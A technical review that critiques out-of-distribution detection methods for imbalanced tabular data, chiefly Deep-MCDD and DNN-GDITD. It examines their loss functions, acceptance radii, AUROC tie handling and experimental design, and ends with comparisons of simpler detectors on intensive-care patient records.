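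The four losses have equal weight in the sum, but their influence differs because they differ in size. If a class follows a Gaussian with σ = 1 in 128 dimensions, the average distance of its rows is 64. When the network gives two classes equal probability for a row, the usual classification loss is 0.69.

### Focal loss

Focal loss was designed for finding objects in photographs. A detector may check about 100,000 locations in an image, and only a few of them contain an object. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, argue that the easy background locations add little loss individually but dominate the total. The ordinary loss is −log p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. Focal loss multiplies it by a factor that shrinks as p approaches one:

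FL(p) = −(1 − p)^γ × log p

The table compares a thousand easy rows (p = 90% each) with one hard row (p = 10%). DNN-GDITD uses γ = 1, while Lin and colleagues got their best results with γ = 2.

| γ | Total loss of 1,000 easy rows | Loss of one hard row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary loss) | 105 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

The formula contains no class counts, so it helps a rare class only if that class's rows are harder for the network to classify than the rest. It also gives mislabelled rows the same extra weight. Lin and colleagues describe focal loss as the opposite of a robust loss, which reduces the influence of rows with large errors. This could be a problem for payment disputes if some recorded fraud types are wrong.

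### Class weights that barely differ

DNN-GDITD accounts for class counts using a weight from *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (Cui, Jia and colleagues, 2019). The simplest weight is one divided by the number of rows in the class. If a rare class has 10 rows and a common class has 1,000, each rare row then counts as much as 100 common ones. Cui and colleagues consider this too strong in many cases, because additional rows of a large class often repeat what earlier rows contain.

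They suppose that a class has N distinct kinds of example. If the first n − 1 rows cover E_(n−1) of them on average, the next row repeats one with probability E_(n−1)/N and otherwise adds a new one. This gives:

E_n = 1 + β × E_(n−1) = (1 − βⁿ) / (1 − β), where β = (N − 1)/N

E_n is the effective number of rows, and each row's loss gets a weight of 1/E_n. With β = 0 all classes have the same weight, and as β approaches 1 the weight approaches 1/n. The user chooses one β for the whole dataset.

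The choice of β affects classification accuracy. Cui and colleagues tried values from 0.9 to 0.9999 on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100, the ordinary softmax loss had an error rate of 29.6%, and the best class-balanced loss reduced it to 25.4%. On CIFAR-100 with a ratio of 200, however, adding the weights with β = 0.9999 raised the softmax error from 65.2% to 74.5%. These experiments measured classification, not the detection of unfamiliar images.

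Chudasama and colleagues state a β of 1/200, which gives N = 1.005, as if each class contained practically one kind of example. The first row of a class counts as 1, the second adds 0.005, and later rows add almost nothing. A class with a single row therefore gets a weight of 1 and any larger class gets 0.995, so class weights differ by at most about 0.5%.

The table shows how much more weight a rare row gets than a common one for several values of β. The last column uses the approximate sizes of the two fraud classes in the Mastercard table.

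| β | 10 and 1,000 rows | 11,500 and 66,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| 1/200 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.995 | 20.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.999 | 63.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9999 | 95.2 | 1.5 |
| Weight of 1/n | 100 | 5.7 |

The value 1/200 may be a slip for 199/200 (0.995). The formula gives 199/200 for N = 200, which is also the number of rows in a training batch. Even with 199/200, the two frauds would have equal weights if n is the number of rows in the class, as Cui and colleagues define it. Both frauds have far more than 200 rows, so their effective numbers would have reached the limit. With either value, the class weights probably contribute little to DNN-GDITD's results on the payment disputes.

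### The accepted radius is not σ

The boundary of class i lies where ζ_i = 0. Solving for the distance r from the centre gives:

r² = 2σ²(σ − d·log σ)

With d = 128, the radius is about 1.4 when σ = 1 and 6.7 when σ = 0.5. A class with a smaller spread can have a larger accepted region because the logarithm is negative for σ below 1, and the formula multiplies it by 128.

The table compares the accepted radius with the typical distance of a row from its class's centre, which is σ√128 if the class follows its Gaussian. The last column gives the share of the class's own rows that fall outside the boundary.

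| σ | Accepted radius | Typical distance | Own rows outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.7 | 2.8 | almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 0.2% |
| 0.6 | 6.9 | 6.8 | 39% |
| 0.7 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 99% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 11.3 | almost 100% |
| 2 | none | 22.6 | 100% |

For σ between about 1.008 and 866, the detector rejects every row, even one exactly at the class centre. Small differences in σ also matter. If a common class has σ = 0.5 and a rare class has σ = 0.7, both have a radius of 6.7, but the detector accepts nearly all of the common class and almost none of the rare one.

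Setting the boundary at exactly σ, as the description of σ as a radius suggests, would not solve the problem, because the share of a Gaussian's values within σ of the centre shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. That share is 68% in one dimension, 39% in two, and practically zero in 128.

The underlying problem is that the rule compares σ, a length, with D, which comes from the logarithm of a density. If we multiply every latent vector, centre and spread by ten, the classes overlap exactly as much as before. But a class that had σ = 0.5 now has σ = 5, and the detector goes from accepting 99.8% of that class's rows to accepting none. Deep-MCDD would still rank the rows in the same order, because every distance would increase by the same constant.

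Training can compensate for this. The score loss penalises training rows that fall outside their own class's boundary, so the network can shrink the classes or adjust the spreads until the rows fit. The latent vectors also need not follow the Gaussians. The calculation therefore does not prove that the trained detector rejects its known classes, but it does mean that a user cannot read σ as a radius, and that the rule may reject too many new rare-class rows if they lie further out than the few rows used in training.

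### Distances where the loss expects probabilities

Focal loss needs a probability between 0 and 1, but EFL1 uses 1/D and EFL2 uses ζ, neither of which is limited to that range. If we put 1/D directly into the formula with γ = 1, the loss for a row's own class is (1 − 1/D) × log D. This loss is 1.04 at D = 4, falls to zero at D = 1, and rises again to 0.69 at D = 0.5. EFL1 would then push rows closer than D = 1 away from their centre, opposing the pull loss.

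The logarithm in EFL1 is undefined for negative distances, which are common when σ is below 1. With σ = 0.5, every row within 6.66 units of the centre has a negative D, and the accepted region ends at 6.68, so EFL1 would be undefined for nearly all accepted rows. Setting σ = 1 avoids this by making all distances zero or more, but the detector then accepts only rows within 1.4 units of the centre.

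EFL2 has a similar problem, because ζ is negative for a rejected row and can be as high as 89 for an accepted one when σ = 0.5. One sign in the paper's Algorithm 1 also differs from the text, which matters because reversing the sign of a loss term reverses what it rewards.

The code may well convert 1/D and ζ into probabilities with a softmax first. This would fit Chudasama and colleagues' description of EFL2 as a loss based on cross-entropy (−log p) that increases the differences between scores. The softmax would keep the probabilities between 0 and 1, but EFL1 would change very little with distance when distances are large. A row with distances of 10 to its own class and 100 to the other would get a probability of only 52% for its own class. If the first distance fell to 0.5, the probability would rise to 88%. If it then dropped just below zero, 1/D would jump from a very large positive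 number to a very large negative one, and the closest class would get the lowest probability.

EFL2 makes more sense under this reading. The softmax of ζ is Deep-MCDD's class probability with σ_i in place of the class bias. This removes the direct advantage that the bias gives a common class, although the network could still learn to place doubtful rows closer to that class. But a wide class would get a small advantage, whether rare or common.

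### Updating the network and the spheres in turn

DNN-GDITD alternates between updating the network's weights and updating the centres and spreads of its spheres, a procedure called block coordinate descent. The early version of Deep-MCDD with explicit radii also alternated between weights and spheres, and Chudasama and colleagues trained their copy of Deep-MCDD the same way.

Dongha Lee and colleagues did not need the alternation for their main, Gaussian version. Their released code, *Multi-class Data Description (Deep-MCDD) for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), trains it with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent. For the version with explicit radii, the code sets each centre to its class average and each radius to the 90th percentile of the class's training distances. A separate radius like this would avoid DNN-GDITD's comparison of σ with D, but it would be too small for a class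 with very few rows.

The released code doesn't learn a separate spread for each class, although the paper presents the separate spreads as part of the method. The code keeps σ at or above 1 by applying a ReLU to log σ, and it starts every log σ at exactly zero. PyTorch, the library it uses, treats the slope of a ReLU at zero as zero, so training never changes log σ. Every class therefore keeps a spread of 1, and the learned spheres are all the same size.

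DNN-GDITD's experiments use the same batch size of 200, three layers of 128 units and five-fold testing as this code, so Chudasama and colleagues may have built on it. If they kept its treatment of σ, every class has a fixed accepted radius of 1.4, no distance is negative, and the network only has to shrink each class to fit inside that radius. That would explain how a detector with these formulas could work in practice, but the spheres would not adapt to rare classes.

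### The objection to Deep-MCDD

Chudasama and colleagues also object to how Deep-MCDD derives its fitting term. To compare a class with a Gaussian, Lee and colleagues represent the class's N_k training rows as a discrete distribution, with an infinitely narrow spike of weight 1/N_k at each row's latent vector. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between this distribution and the Gaussian has one part that measures how well the Gaussian fits the rows and another that depends only on the spikes. Lee and colleagues calculate the second part as log(1/N_k), which is −3.0 for a class of 20 rows.

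The objection has some mathematical merit, since the divergence between a set of spikes and a smooth Gaussian is infinite. But it doesn't affect training, because the disputed part contains no weights, centres or spreads, so its gradient is zero. The rest is the maximum-likelihood fit, which can be justified without a divergence.

The entropy of a smooth estimate of the class's distribution would depend on the network's weights, so minimising the full divergence would push the network to keep the class's rows spread out rather than collapse them to a point. None of DNN-GDITD's four losses has this effect.

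The new score also barely changes which rows rank as most unfamiliar. If DNN-GDITD ranks rows by their highest ζ_i, its novelty score is the minimum of D_i − σ_i, while Deep-MCDD uses the minimum of D_i. The two rankings are identical when all the spreads σ_i are equal. If the spreads lie between 0.5 and 1, subtracting them shifts the classes relative to each other by at most 0.5, whereas distances in 128 dimensions typically vary by several units within a single class. Any substantial advantage in AUROC would therefore have to come from the latent space that the four losses produce.

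## What the inventors' held-out-class experiments show

The inventors of Deep-MCDD and DNN-GDITD measured how well their latent spaces separate known classes from unknown ones by leaving classes out of training.

### Thirty-four held-out classes

Dongha Lee and colleagues used four public tables. Gas Sensor contains readings for six gases, and Shuttle has nine columns and seven classes. Drive Diagnosis contains features of the electric current in a motor, and MNIST contains handwritten digits with one column per pixel. All the columns are numeric, so none of the tables has a categorical column such as merchant category.

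The inventors held out each class in turn, which gave 34 experiments. In each experiment they split the known rows into five parts (folds), trained on four and tested on the fifth together with every row of the held-out class. They repeated this for all five folds and averaged the results. They compared their method with the softmax baseline and the Mahalanobis distance, both applied to a softmax network with the same three layers of 128 units.

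The table shows the average AUROC over the held-out classes, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Table | Rows | Classes | Softmax baseline | Mahalanobis distance | Deep-MCDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas Sensor | 13,910 | 6 | 74.3% (49.5–95.9) | 87.7% (69.9–96.7) | 98.0% (96.1–99.7) |
| Shuttle | 58,000 | 7 | 60.6% (0.0–98.1) | 98.9% (96.8–99.9) | 99.4% (97.5–100.0) |
| Drive Diagnosis | 58,509 | 11 | 42.5% (4.4–81.7) | 83.8% (66.7–100.0) | 87.0% (62.8–99.6) |
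| MNIST | 70,000 | 10 | 73.6% (49.4–90.4) | 72.9% (57.8–88.8) | 88.7% (81.2–95.3) |

Deep-MCDD had the highest AUROC in 26 of the 34 experiments, the Mahalanobis distance in seven and the softmax baseline in one. Deep-MCDD also classified rows from the known classes about as accurately as the softmax network on the first three tables. On MNIST its accuracy was between 0.8 and 3 points lower, a small loss that Lee and colleagues do not mention when they describe the accuracy as uncompromised.

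On Drive Diagnosis, detection performance depends heavily on which class is held out. With a threshold that accepts 85% of the known rows, Deep-MCDD flags 99.8% of class 10 but only 28.4% of class 9. The Mahalanobis distance has a higher AUROC than Deep-MCDD on six of the eleven classes. Its AUROC is 84.7% on class 9, compared with 62.8% for Deep-MCDD, but on class 4 it is 66.7%, compared with 94.0%. *Dataset for Sensorless Drive Diagnosis* (Bator, 2013) describes the classes as different conditions of a motor with intact and defective components. An engineer can't tell from these results which detector would catch the next unknown fault.

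Some of Shuttle's classes are tiny. The softmax baseline's AUROC of 0.00% and AUPR of 99.24% come from holding out class 6, and these two figures are consistent only if the class has about 13 rows. When class 6 is a known class, the network trains on about ten of its rows, and each test fold contains two or three. This makes Shuttle a natural test of rare classes, but the study doesn't report results for individual known classes. A detector could therefore flag every test row of class 6 without visibly changing any of the reported figures.

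In the image experiments, where the unfamiliar inputs came from other datasets, Deep-MCDD had the highest AUROC in 16 of 18 comparisons. In the other two, the Mahalanobis distance was slightly better at separating CIFAR-10 from images of house numbers.

### Ties that count as errors

Ten of the 34 softmax AUROCs are below 50%, and six of those are on Drive Diagnosis. The AUROC for class 9 is 4.4%, which would normally mean that the ranking is nearly perfect but inverted. Reversing it would give 95.6%, which is better than either of the other detectors on that class.

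Rounding is a more likely explanation. Neural networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, which store a probability as exactly 1 if it is within about 0.00000003 of 1. This happens when the top class leads the others by about 17 in raw score, and a network that classifies 99.7% of its rows correctly may well have that lead on most of them. Known and unknown rows then tie at a probability of 1. AUROC normally counts a tie as half a correct ranking, but the evaluation function in the team's released code for *Multi-class Data Description (Deep-MCDD) for Out-of-distribution Detection* counts it as a wrong one.

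Suppose a detector cannot distinguish known from unknown rows, and 80% of each have a stored probability of 1. Then 64% of the pairs of one known and one unknown row are ties. The usual calculation gives an AUROC of 50%, but the released function gives 18%.

The released scripts train only Deep-MCDD, whose distances rarely tie, so it is not certain that the team evaluated the softmax baseline with the same function. The 0.00% on Shuttle is strong evidence that they did. If all 13 held-out rows have a stored probability of 1, no known row can score higher. Without ties, all 13 would have to score higher than every one of about 11,600 known rows in every fold.

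Counting ties as half would raise the softmax average on Drive Diagnosis to 71% at most, still well below the other two detectors. Using unrounded scores could change the ranking in either direction. For now, the softmax column is a poor estimate of how well the baseline can perform on these tables. Deep-MCDD's advantage over the Mahalanobis distance is therefore more trustworthy than its advantage over softmax.

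The same code tests the network after every pass through the training data and keeps the version with the best accuracy on test rows from the known classes. This makes the reported accuracy slightly too high. It should matter less for the detection results, because the code does not use them to choose the version.

### One held-out class per table, with fewer and fewer rare rows

Chudasama and colleagues tested DNN-GDITD on the payment disputes and on three of the same public tables: Gas Sensor, Drive Diagnosis and MNIST. They held out only one class per table, the legitimate disputes in the payment data and class 0 in the public tables. They compared their method with the softmax baseline, the Mahalanobis distance and Deep-MCDD.

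To vary the imbalance, the inventors picked one known class per table as the rare class and randomly discarded some of its rows. They kept 100%, 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% or 10% of that class's rows in the public tables and 100%, 30% or 25% in the payment disputes, for 21 settings in all. They used five folds and describe the figures as the best results from each algorithm, but don't say what they chose from or how much the folds differed.

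The table gives the AUROC with the whole rare class and with the smallest share of it. The last two columns are for the smallest share. Rare-class AUPR measures how well a model's scores pick out rare-class rows.

| Table | Method | AUROC, whole rare class | AUROC, smallest share | ID accuracy | Rare-class AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment disputes | Softmax baseline | 48.4% | 45.4% | 99.4% | 94.5% |
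| | Mahalanobis distance | 78.1% | 75.1% | 92.1% | 5.0% |
| | Deep-MCDD | 90.7% | 90.3% | 99.2% | 95.0% |
| | DNN-GDITD | 91.5% | 92.1% | 99.3% | 95.7% |
| Gas Sensor | Softmax baseline | 60.2% | 58.6% | 99.7% | 96.0% |
| | Mahalanobis distance | 92.8% | 93.2% | 78.8% | 1.9% |
| | Deep-MCDD | 95.9% | 92.4% | 99.7% | 96.2% |
| | DNN-GDITD | 97.6% | 96.1% | 99.7% | 96.2% |
| Drive Diagnosis | Softmax baseline | 23.5% | 26.2% | 99.7% | 98.6% |
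| | Mahalanobis distance | 78.9% | 71.0% | 93.9% | 1.6% |
| | Deep-MCDD | 80.3% | 78.1% | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| | DNN-GDITD | 83.4% | 83.6% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| MNIST | Softmax baseline | 80.1% | 84.1% | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| | Mahalanobis distance | 81.1% | 76.5% | 95.9% | 41.7% |
| | Deep-MCDD | 91.4% | 91.6% | 97.2% | 97.1% |
| | DNN-GDITD | 93.2% | 92.8% | 97.2% | 96.8% |

DNN-GDITD had the highest AUROC in all 21 settings, on average 3.0 points above the next-best method. Its rare-class results are less impressive for a method built for imbalanced data. On these tables, its rare-class AUPR is on average 0.1 points above that of Deep-MCDD and 0.3 points above that of the ordinary softmax classifier, which uses no special losses.

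One reason may be that even the rare classes have more than 100 training rows. Vergara (2015), in *gas-drift*, lists 1,641 rows for the smallest class in Gas Sensor and 3,009 for the largest. Keeping 10% of the smallest class leaves 164 rows, or about 130 for training. In the earlier calculation with 128 latent features, uncertainty about the centre hardly mattered with 200 rows but became serious with 20. The experiment therefore tests the effect of a class having a small share of the data, but gives little evidence about classes with only a handful of rows.

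The Mahalanobis figures for the rare class look wrong. On the payment disputes, the method's rare-class AUPR was 15.8%, 4.4% and 5.0% when 100%, 30% and 25% of the first-party fraud was kept. Random guessing among the known rows would give 14.8%, 5.0% and 4.2%. Yet when all the first-party fraud was kept, the method classified 97.7% of known rows correctly, so it must have recognised at least 84% of the first-party frauds. A likely explanation is that the AUPR was calculated from a score that is not specific to the rare class, such as the distance to the nearest centre of any class.

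The close match with the guessing levels also suggests that Chudasama's team removed rare rows from the test set as well as the training set. If so, part of every method's decline in rare-class AUPR comes from the lower guessing level.

Two figures that a user would need are missing. One is the share of rare-class rows that the detector flags as unfamiliar, which is the error that motivated the method. This share can be high even when rare-class AUPR is high, because a detector can rank first-party frauds above third-party frauds and still refer most of the first-party frauds to a reviewer. The other is the error rate of DNN-GDITD's built-in rule. The reported TNR at 85% TPR doesn't provide this rate because it uses a different threshold. Chudasama and colleagues describe the rule as conservative. If their ID accuracy of 99.3% counts flagged rows as mistakes, the rule flags fewer than 1%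 of known rows and is not conservative. If they calculated accuracy without the rule, the paper gives no evidence of how often the rule raises false alarms.

### Does imbalance make the other detectors worse?

Chudasama and colleagues conclude that detection gets drastically worse for all the baselines as the rare class shrinks, while DNN-GDITD stays consistent. Their results only partly support this. AUROC fell in eight of the twelve combinations of baseline and dataset, and rose in the other four, when the rare class was reduced from its full size to the smallest share. The largest fall was 7.9 points, for the Mahalanobis distance on Drive Diagnosis. The softmax baseline on MNIST improved by 4.0 points.

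The results in between are erratic. As the rare class of Drive Diagnosis shrinks, the AUROC of Deep-MCDD goes from 80.3% to 77.0%, 75.3%, 83.0%, 82.6% and 78.1%. DNN-GDITD does best with 15% of the rare class, scoring 88.7%, compared with 83.4% with the whole class. There is no obvious reason why discarding 85% of a class should raise a detector's AUROC by five points, so much of this variation is probably chance. If so, one method's results can vary by chance by more than the average margin between DNN-GDITD and its closest competitor.

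The Gas Sensor results may also contain a copying error, because Deep-MCDD has the same five figures, to two decimal places, with 15% and with 10% of the rare class. DNN-GDITD has its largest leads in that table at these two settings, 4.8 and 2.9 points, compared with an average of 0.6 points at the other four.

### Twenty-one settings from four tables

Chudasama's team used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether DNN-GDITD's lead over the second-best method in each setting could be due to chance. The test gives the probability of differences this lopsided if each were equally likely to favour either method. For TNR and AUROC, they report p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, the smallest value possible with 21 differences. All 21 favour DNN-GDITD, and the probability of them all sharing one sign by chance is 2 × (1/2)²¹, which equals the reported p. For AUPR, where DNN-GDITD came first in 20 of the 21 settings,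 p is 4.5 × 10⁻⁶.

The calculation treats the settings as independent, but they reuse four tables. On Drive Diagnosis, all six settings hold out class 0 and share at least 91% of their known rows. If class 0 happens to suit DNN-GDITD, that advantage is counted six times. With one result from each of four independent tables, even four wins could not give a two-sided p-value below 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%.

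Holding out a single class per table is the greater weakness. In the Deep-MCDD study, which of two detectors did better on Drive Diagnosis depended on the held-out class. The average AUROC of Wu and colleagues' detector fell from 81.8% to 68.9% when they held out the second-smallest class of each table instead of the smallest. DNN-GDITD's lead on four classes is encouraging, but nobody knows whether it would hold on the other ten classes of Drive Diagnosis.

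### An AUPR of 86% from a detector that guesses

The mix of rows in the test set can explain why the softmax baseline has a high AUPR on the payment disputes despite an AUROC below 50%. The dataset has 46 legitimate disputes for every 54 frauds. If the team built its folds as Lee's team did, each test set contains all the held-out legitimate disputes and a fifth of the known frauds. That is 46 parts legitimate disputes to 10.8 parts fraud, so 81% of the rows are OOD. With OOD rows as the positives, random guessing gives an AUPR of 81%.

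The paper does not describe the folds in enough detail to confirm this, but an ordinary split would make only 46% of the test rows OOD, and a detector that ranks rows no better than chance could hardly reach 86% on such a split. If the share is 81%, Deep-MCDD's 97.4% and DNN-GDITD's 97.5% are still good results, but they should be compared on a scale from 81% to 100%.

The low softmax AUROC may also be partly due to ties. The softmax baseline scores 23.5% on class 0 of Drive Diagnosis, close to the 20.8% in the earlier study, as expected if both teams used the same evaluation function.

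### What each loss contributes

Chudasama and colleagues tested DNN-GDITD's four losses on the Gas Sensor dataset, using the whole rare class. They removed each loss in turn and also trained with each one alone. With all four losses, the method has an AUPR of 97.2% for OOD rows and 99.6% for the rare class.

| Loss | OOD AUPR without it | OOD AUPR with it alone | Rare-class AUPR without it | Rare-class AUPR with it alone |
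|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull loss | 96.71% | 77.40% | 99.51% | 97.19% |
| Score loss | 93.75% | 94.77% | 99.27% | 99.36% |
| EFL1 (focal, distances) | 95.08% | 97.03% | 99.57% | 98.58% |
| EFL2 (focal, scores) | 97.02% | 43.86% | 99.53% | 13.10% |

Removing either focal loss barely changes the rare-class AUPR, which falls by 0.03 points without EFL1 and by 0.07 without EFL2. This agrees with the earlier calculation that their class weights barely differ. However, the test was unlikely to show a benefit anyway, because the largest class in this version of the table is less than twice the size of the smallest and the rare-class AUPR is already close to 100%. Running the same comparison with 10% of the rare class would have been more informative.

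The score loss matters most for detecting OOD rows, since removing it lowers performance by 3.4 points. EFL1 alone comes within 0.2 points of the full method. The paper states that only the score loss works better alone than the other three losses combined, but by OOD AUPR, so does EFL1. A detector with one or two of the losses might therefore do just as well, at least on this table.

EFL2 alone reaches 99.6% accuracy on the known classes but a rare-class AUPR of 13.1%. Its scores evidently identify the right class within each row but are not comparable between rows. A detector has to compare rows, so accuracy on the known classes does not indicate how well it works.

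### The same held-out class in both papers

Both teams held out class 0 of Gas Sensor, Drive Diagnosis and MNIST. If they numbered the classes the same way, comparing their results gives a rough check of how well the baselines reproduce. The table gives AUROC, with the Deep-MCDD paper's figure first and the DNN-GDITD paper's second.

| Table | Softmax baseline | Mahalanobis distance | Deep-MCDD | DNN-GDITD |
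|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas Sensor | 57.5%, 60.2% | 95.9%, 92.8% | 96.1%, 95.9% | 97.6% |
| Drive Diagnosis | 20.8%, 23.5% | 91.3%, 78.9% | 83.7%, 80.3% | 83.4% |
| MNIST | 82.9%, 80.1% | 84.1%, 81.1% | 91.0%, 91.4% | 93.2% |

Most pairs differ by about three points or less, which is reassuring, but a three-point difference is also about as large as DNN-GDITD's average lead. The exception is the Mahalanobis distance on Drive Diagnosis. It reached 91.3% in the earlier paper, while DNN-GDITD reached 83.4% in the later one. The gap in TNR at 85% TPR is wider, at 82.2% against 66.5%. If the two experiments were equivalent, a method from 2018 would beat DNN-GDITD on this class.

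The two softmax networks were not quite equivalent, because Lee's team trained with a learning rate of 0.01 and Chudasama's team with 0.001. Undertraining does not seem to explain the weaker Mahalanobis result in the later paper, because the network's accuracy on known rows was higher there (99.8% against 98.5%). Undertraining may explain the weaker Deep-MCDD result, though. In the later paper, Deep-MCDD's accuracy on Drive Diagnosis is 99.8% with 30% of the rare class but 95.2% with the whole class, which is the setting that matters here, so at least some of its training runs in that setting may have gone badly.

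The table sizes also differ between papers. Chudasama and colleagues list 30,000 rows for Gas Sensor and 120,000 for Drive Diagnosis. The public source of the first table, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012), has 13,910 rows, and Bator gives 58,509 for the second. The Deep-MCDD paper lists these same smaller sizes. Chudasama and colleagues do not explain why their figures are slightly more than double. The difference may be a clerical error, but if the team enlarged the tables before splitting them into folds, copies or near-copies of test rows could have ended up in the training data. This would make rows from known classes easier to recognize than they should be.

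The team generated the payment table with a modified version of SMOTE. If they generated it before making the folds, training and test rows may derive from the same original disputes. Genuine disputes could then be harder to tell from unknown ones than the 91% to 93% AUROC suggests.

### The missing baselines

Each paper compared the competing methods on the same rows and held-out classes, using networks of the same size. The Deep-MCDD study is therefore good evidence that training for compact classes improves on the Mahalanobis distance more often than not, at least in a small network on numeric columns. The DNN-GDITD study is weaker evidence of a further gain of a few points. Neither study can show whether a data team should use such a network at all, because every detector on the tables above depends on one.

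The simplest alternative uses no network and measures the distance to the nearest training rows in the original columns. Gas Sensor looks like an easy case for it. Vergara lists an error rate of about 1% for a plain nearest-neighbour classifier, so rows of the same gas already lie close together before any training. The same distances might also separate the held-out gas, which would make Deep-MCDD's 98.0% much less impressive. They might not, because a method can classify known gases well and still fail to detect a new one, but the experiment would take only minutes to run.

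Another alternative is an isolation forest, which splits the rows at random thresholds and treats a row as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the rest. It needs no class labels and little tuning. Boosted trees are also missing, although they are a standard classifier for tables, and disagreement between several boosted models has worked well as a novelty score elsewhere.

Lee and colleagues included two detectors that ignore class labels, Deep SVDD and ALAD. ALAD flags rows that a generative network reconstructs badly. Deep-MCDD clearly outperformed both, and the team concluded that class labels help a network learn features for detection. But Deep SVDD can be a weak baseline on tables. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), a study of outlier detection in tables, reports an AUROC of 55.0% for Deep SVDD on the annthyroid dataset, compared with 92.8% for nearest neighbours and 90.3% for an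 isolation forest. On the backdoor dataset, Deep SVDD reached 91.1%, between the isolation forest's 74.9% and nearest neighbours' 93.8%.

Random folds make all the detectors look better than they would in use. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift at Different Concentrations* (2013) divides the gas readings into ten batches, recorded over 36 months as the sensors drifted. Random folds spread every batch across the training and test sets, so they don't test whether a detector accepts a known gas from a month absent from the training data.

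## Independent comparisons on hospital records

Three studies of intensive-care patients include some of the simple baselines that the inventors left out. None of the studies tests Deep-MCDD or DNN-GDITD, so their results can't be used to rank those two methods, but they do show how well simpler detectors perform. Giovanni Cinà co-wrote all three studies, as well as the theorem on scaling a single feature, so the studies are not independent of one another, although they are independent of most of the detectors' inventors.

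### Why intensive care is a fitting test

The usual task is to use data from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether they will die in hospital. Death is the rare class. In the benchmark of Azizmalayeri and colleagues, 6.8% of the 54,826 eICU patients and 12.6% of the 18,180 MIMIC-IV patients died. The columns include both measurements, such as heart rate and blood pH, and categories, such as sex and type of admission.

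The two databases also differ in ways that a new hospital would differ from the one that supplied the training data. MIMIC-IV comes from one hospital in Boston, and eICU comes from many across the United States. *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* compared MIMIC-IV with 5,000 eICU patients from about 200 hospitals and found that eICU had lower mortality (9.2% vs. 10.9%), fewer long stays (25.6% vs. 32.0%) and different coding conventions.

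The classifiers in these studies predict whether a patient survives or dies, so no unknown class can appear. The OOD patients instead come from new populations, whereas the experiments that introduced the detection methods used held-out gases and motor faults as OOD data.

### Three detectors that need no classifier

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the rows of a table vary most. Probabilistic PCA (PPCA) fits a single Gaussian to all the training rows, keeping the measured variance in the main directions and using the average of the remaining variances for every other direction. Rows with low density under this Gaussian get high novelty scores.

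PPCA is in effect a Mahalanobis distance on the original columns, with one centre for all classes. Suppose a table contains only systolic and diastolic blood pressure, each standardised to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The variance is 1.9 in the direction where both rise together and 0.1 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. A patient with both pressures two standard deviations above the mean has a squared distance of 8/1.9 = 4.2. If one pressure is two standard deviations above and the other two below, the squared distance is 8/0.1 = 80, although each value is no more unusual by itself.

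An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each row into a few numbers and then reconstructs the row from them. Its novelty score is the reconstruction error, which should be larger for rows unlike those it was trained on.

Local outlier factor (LOF) compares a row's surroundings with those of its neighbours. The density around a row is roughly one divided by the average distance to its k nearest training rows, and the score is:

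LOF(x) = average density around the k neighbours of x / density around x

An LOF score near 1 means the row lies about as close to its neighbours as they lie to theirs. Suppose neighbouring rows are 1 unit apart in a common class and 1.6 units apart in a rare one. A new rare-class row 1.6 units from its neighbours scores about 1, while a row 1.6 units from the nearest common-class rows scores about 1.6. A plain nearest-neighbour detector gives both rows the same score. LOF can compensate for the low density of a rare class if the class has more than k training rows.

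### Held-out patient groups

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) used eICU and MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database. They summarised 14 clinical measurements in 588 columns by computing six statistics for each over seven time windows. With help from medical professionals, they chose groups to leave out of training and treat as OOD: newborns, men, women, two ethnic groups, planned admissions, emergency admissions, and patients with one of four diagnoses.

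The comparison covered ordinary neural networks with and without calibrated probabilities, logistic regression, networks with dropout, a Bayesian neural network and three kinds of ensemble. Except for newborns in MIMIC-III, none of these models reliably separated the held-out patient groups from patients resembling the training data. The two baselines, PPCA and an autoencoder, also struggled with the other groups, but their failures were less severe.

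Failing to detect a group matters less if the model still predicts well for it. In eICU, an ordinary network trained without women had a mortality AUROC of 83% on women, compared with 84% for a network trained and tested on everyone. Newborns were the one group that stood out as out-of-distribution, and they also had the worst predictions. Networks trained without them had an AUROC of about 35% on them, which is worse than guessing.

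The results were more worrying for emergency admissions in MIMIC-III, where the detectors did barely better than guessing and the networks' mortality AUROC fell to about 74%. Ulmer and colleagues warn that several patients might receive confident but poor predictions before anyone noticed. However, some of the fall may be due to a shortage of training data, since emergency patients made up 87% of the data and the networks had only the remaining 13% to learn from. In eICU, where the emergency group was about 3% of the data, the AUROC was 82%.

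The team also corrupted the data by multiplying one randomly chosen column by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. Most classifier-based measures got worse as the factor increased and ended well below 50%, as expected from the theorems on overconfidence. Performance improved for PPCA, the autoencoder, the Bayesian network and an "anchored" ensemble, which pulls each member towards a different random point to keep the members diverse. The Bayesian network is a poor solution, though, because it predicted mortality with an AUROC of only 61% to 63%, compared with about 85% for most of the other models.

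### Choosing patients for a test

A hospital cannot test a detector on every kind of unfamiliar patient. Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, recommend three kinds of test group:

- patients outside fixed criteria for the model's use, such as an age range
- patients outside criteria that can change during a stay, such as being on a ventilator
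- patients with a new or underrepresented disease

One comparison tested detectors on records from an Amsterdam intensive-care unit, where a model predicts whether patients will die or return to intensive care within a week of discharge. In one test, the in-distribution patients were those on their last day in the unit. For most detectors, AUROC rose with the number of days the other patients had left to stay, which suggests that the scores track a real clinical difference.

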